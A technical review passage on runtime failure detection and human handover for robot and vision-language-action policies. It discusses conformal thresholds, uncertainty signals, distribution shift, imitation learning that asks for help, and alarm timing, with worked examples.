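Suppose a policy fails in 100 of 1,000 runs. The first rule would catch 91 of the failures but interrupt 315 of the 900 successful runs, so more than three quarters of its alarms would be false. The conformal guarantee doesn't apply to that rule, because a small chance of a false alarm at each step adds up over a run. Where the guarantee does apply, the researchers allowed false alarm rates of 1 to 10%, but the observed rates with both signals were 13 and 16%. One likely reason is that the tests included successful runs with altered objects and starting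 positions, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

### When disagreement measures the wrong thing

Some VLA systems sample several candidate actions and execute the one that a scoring program rates highest. This doesn't help if every candidate is unsafe. In *BOKBO*, Singh, Happi and colleagues (2026) add the option of executing none of them and ask which score should trigger it. Disagreement among the candidates seems appealing because it requires no extra computation.

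In their main experiment, each candidate is the policy's action a₀ plus random noise, a_k = a₀ + σξ_k. The difference between two candidates is therefore

a_j − a_k = σ(ξ_j − ξ_k).

The policy's action cancels out, so the disagreement depends only on the noise and its size σ, which the engineer chose. It would be the same whether the robot faced a familiar cup or an unknown animal. As expected from the algebra, disagreement in the experiment had a correlation of 0.98 with σ and about zero with safety violations. A measure of the policy's confidence did no better at predicting violations. A separate network trained to predict them from camera images, the robot's state and the proposed actions reached an absolute correlation of 0.38.

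When the candidates came from the policy's own randomness instead, the correlation between disagreement and violations rose to 0.20. So disagreement can carry information about the policy, but only if it depends on how the policy responds to the situation.

*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) meets that condition by perturbing the network's weights instead of its actions. The method runs the original policy and four slightly altered copies, and measures how much their five proposed actions differ. The same change in weights may barely affect the action in a familiar scene but alter it greatly in an unfamiliar one.

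They tested this on LIBERO-PRO, which changes the scenes of familiar simulated tasks. When objects were moved in one group of tasks, the AUC was 96.1%, compared with 94.3% for sampling actions from a single network. In another group it was only 64.0%, compared with 48.4% for sampling. A distance-based score got 36.9% there, which means failed runs usually scored as more familiar than successful ones. A robot could produce that result by confidently reaching for where an object used to be, and copies of a network won't disagree if they all make that mistake.

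BOKBO uses the learned predictor. It declined to act about a fifth of the time, which reduced violations from 8.6% to 3.1% of executed decisions. A violation is contact force above a limit set separately for each task from expert demonstrations. With a single limit of 50 newtons for every task, the violation rate would have been 45%, and 92% of the expert's demonstrations with the butter would have exceeded that limit.

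According to BOKBO's theorem, at most a share ε of *executed* decisions will be unsafe, but the formula for its threshold limits unsafe executions as a share of *all* decisions. With ε = 5%, the formula allows 50 unsafe executions in 1,000 decisions. If the robot declines to act 220 times, those 50 are 6.4% of the 780 decisions it executes, more than the 5% in the theorem.

### Calibrating for a world that has changed

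A conformal threshold is valid when new runs resemble the calibration runs, but a robot needs a monitor most when they don't. In *ENCP*, Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026) tested both cases on simulated agents that follow directions through buildings. At each step, the method lists the plausible moves, and the agent can ask for help if there are too many. When calibration and test routes came from the same pool, the rate at which the list contained the right move at every step was within 0.2 percentage points of the promised rate, on average. In buildings that the calibration hadn't covered, the rate was lower.

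Xu and colleagues saw the same problem on real robots. When they crumpled the towel before the robot started, or used a towel of a new colour, most detectors did worse if their thresholds had been set on ordinary runs. In some cases the detectors flagged most runs, including nearly all the successful ones. Xu and colleagues note that many of these successes were slow and jerky, and suggest that an alarm may have been appropriate for some of them. A failure that looks familiar to the detector is more dangerous than a false alarm, and a guarantee on the false-alarm rate does not limit how often such failures happen.

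One remedy is to calibrate on deliberately altered runs, called *contrast sets*. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) add distracting objects and reword instructions, rerun the policy, and use the results to train a SAFE-style classifier and to set its threshold. They compare detectors by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught.

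| Test | Always sound the alarm | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π0 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Simulation, OpenVLA | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Real robot, π0 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Real robot, π0-FAST | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST beat SAFE in every test, but on the real robot with π0 both did worse than an alarm that always sounds. Such an alarm gets a high F1 score when most runs fail, and the detectors' scores are averages over nine thresholds, some of which were probably poor choices. Even so, the gain is modest. Contrast sets also give no guarantee for changes that nobody thought to include, and Rajaprakash and colleagues don't assume that altered and ordinary runs are interchangeable.

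*Reweighting* can restore the guarantee if the engineer knows how the mix of situations has changed. Suppose 90% of the calibration runs were on dry floors and 10% on wet ones, and the new building is half wet. Each dry run gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and each wet run a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and the engineer sets the threshold from the weighted scores. The false-alarm limit holds again if these ratios are right and the robot's behaviour on each kind of floor hasn't changed. Feliren and colleagues mention this method but note that it needs the ratios, which are hard to estimate for camera images. Reweighting also can't work if none of the calibration runs were on wet floors.

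The threshold can also adjust automatically during use, which Xu and colleagues suggest as future work. A simple rule for a 5% false-alarm rate would raise the threshold by 0.95 units after each false alarm and lower it by 0.05 units after each successful run without one. The changes cancel when one successful run in 20 has a false alarm. As long as the threshold stays within a fixed range, the long-run rate must approach 5%, even if the environment keeps changing. However, the rule doesn't guarantee the rate on any particular day. It also requires someone to identify which alarms were false, and if the robot stopped, there may be no way to tell whether it would have succeeded.

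### Handing control to the expert

In early work on handovers, the expert was available throughout training. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, introduced SafeDAgger, a version of DAgger in which a second network predicts whether the policy's action would differ too much from the expert's. If so, the expert drives, and the policy later trains on those moments. In a racing simulator, SafeDAgger needed far fewer answers from the expert than DAgger and produced a policy that crashed less. But it compared only steering, so a policy that steered correctly but failed to brake would have counted as safe.

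Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, argue that one limit on the difference can't suit every state, since an error that is harmless in the middle of a room may be serious beside a wall. They train several networks on the same data and let the policy act only if two conditions hold:

- The networks' average action is close to the expert's.
- The networks agree closely with one another.

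The second condition is a proxy for distance from danger. If experts stay away from walls, the networks have little training data from near the walls and should disagree there. This assumption holds in the corridor, where the recordings stop 0.3 m short of each wall, but it would fail for an expert who has to work close to danger. A robot that learns to trim a hedge beside a power cable has plenty of training data from near the cable, so its networks may agree closely there.

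Checking the first condition requires the expert to supply an action even while the policy is in control. *CubeDAgger* (2025) counts this as an advantage because a person who is already steering doesn't need time to react. Zhang and Cho are less optimistic about such arrangements, since people steer badly when the car doesn't respond to them, and constant steering tires them.

Sometimes a robot only needs a person to answer a question. In Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy's *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), the robot predicts the outcomes of several plans, and a vision-language model compares them with the instruction. If several plans remain plausible, the robot asks what the user meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over and then learns from the correction. The threshold for keeping an option again comes from conformal prediction, so the guarantee holds only under the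 usual condition.

### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) offers a guarantee that holds even when new situations don't resemble old ones. The imitator learns while it acts, in an environment that never resets. This matters when harm can't be undone, because an agent can't safely learn about such harm by trial and error.

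The imitator starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a prior probability, and updates those probabilities whenever the demonstrator acts. It then keeps a set of leading models, which includes each model whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and every model ranked above it. With a smaller α, the set includes more models and the imitator is more cautious.

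For each action, the imitator uses the *lowest* probability that any leading model gives it. These numbers usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability θ it asks the demonstrator to act. Suppose two leading models describe a driver as follows:

| | Left | Straight | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 20% | 10% | 100% |
| Model B | 60% | 10% | 30% | 100% |
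| Imitator acts alone | 60% | 10% | 10% | 80% |

The imitator asks the demonstrator to drive in the other 20% of cases. If model A is correct, the total chance of turning right is 10% + 20% × 10% = 12%, compared with 10% if the demonstrator always drove.

As long as the true model is in the leading set, the imitator is at most 1 + θ times as likely as the demonstrator to take any given action. These factors multiply over several steps, so with θ = 0.2 for ten steps, an accident with a probability of one in a million under the demonstrator could become at most about 6.2 times as likely (1.2¹⁰). An action that the demonstrator would never take keeps a probability of zero, even in strange situations.

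Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays in the leading set throughout with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the model's prior probability. They also prove that the expected sum of θ³ over all steps is finite, so questions become rarer, though they may never stop. Their final theorem bounds how likely a bad event can become, based on its probability under the demonstrator.

In their toy example, the imitator takes over from a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator has 531,441 possible models and runs for 32,768 steps, about three in eight of which call for a recommendation. Over 20 trials, it asked for help an average of 487 times per trial, and no client left in any of them.

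The theorem is much weaker than this result. With the example's numbers, its bound on the probability of a bad event over the whole run falls below 100% only if the event's probability under the demonstrator has more than 10¹⁹ zeros after the decimal point. In practice, this makes the theorem useful only for things the demonstrator never does, which excludes things they do once in a million runs. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α and w disappointing and don't know whether it can be improved.

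The guarantee also needs several assumptions:

- The list contains an exact model of the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues admit that this is often unrealistic for a real person.
- The engineer chooses an α well below that model's prior probability, which nobody knows.
- The environment and the demonstrator respond in the same way whoever chose the action.
- The demonstrator is always available to act.

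In theory, the list could contain every computer program that runs in linear time. The imitator would then be computable but far from practical, because it would have to compare the predictions of an enormous number of programs at every step. The travel agent's half-million models were manageable partly because each one splits into 12 independent features.

The guarantee is also relative to the demonstrator. The corridor expert hits the wall on a mopped floor, so an imitator that asked this expert for help would hit it too. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, take a related approach in which the agent pursues high reward and applies a mentor's advice to similar states. They prove that the agent's shortfall in reward and the number of questions it asks both grow more slowly than the number of steps.

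### Time to react and a safe place to stop

An alarm prevents harm only if it comes early enough and the robot has a safe fallback. If a detector catches 91% of failures, half of those alarms come in time, and the fallback then works 90% of the time, the system prevents only about 41% of failures.

Published alarm times are hard to use for this calculation, because researchers usually measure them from the start of the run rather than back from the harm. SAFE marks by hand the moment when each failed run went wrong, and reports that its detector could sometimes sound the alarm before then. In several of Xu and colleagues' examples, the alarm came just as the object slipped from the gripper, which is too late to save a wine glass, though not a wooden block.

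For a moving machine, the alarm has to come before failure is unavoidable. The car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 10 m to stop from 10 m/s. If the alarm sounds 12 m from the tree and the brakes respond 0.3 seconds later, the car has only 9 m left and hits the tree at about 3 m/s.

A robot arm over a table can often just stop, and TAIL-Safe tries to steer it back to where its policy works. A car in the fast lane of a motorway can't safely stop, and steering it back to where its policy works requires working sensors. Geiger and Straehle's motorway policy always keeps an escape manoeuvre ready, but it relies on knowing where the other cars are. If the camera has failed, the only option left may be for the passenger to take over. If the passenger needs five seconds to look up and take the wheel, a car moving at 30 m/s travels 150 m in that time.
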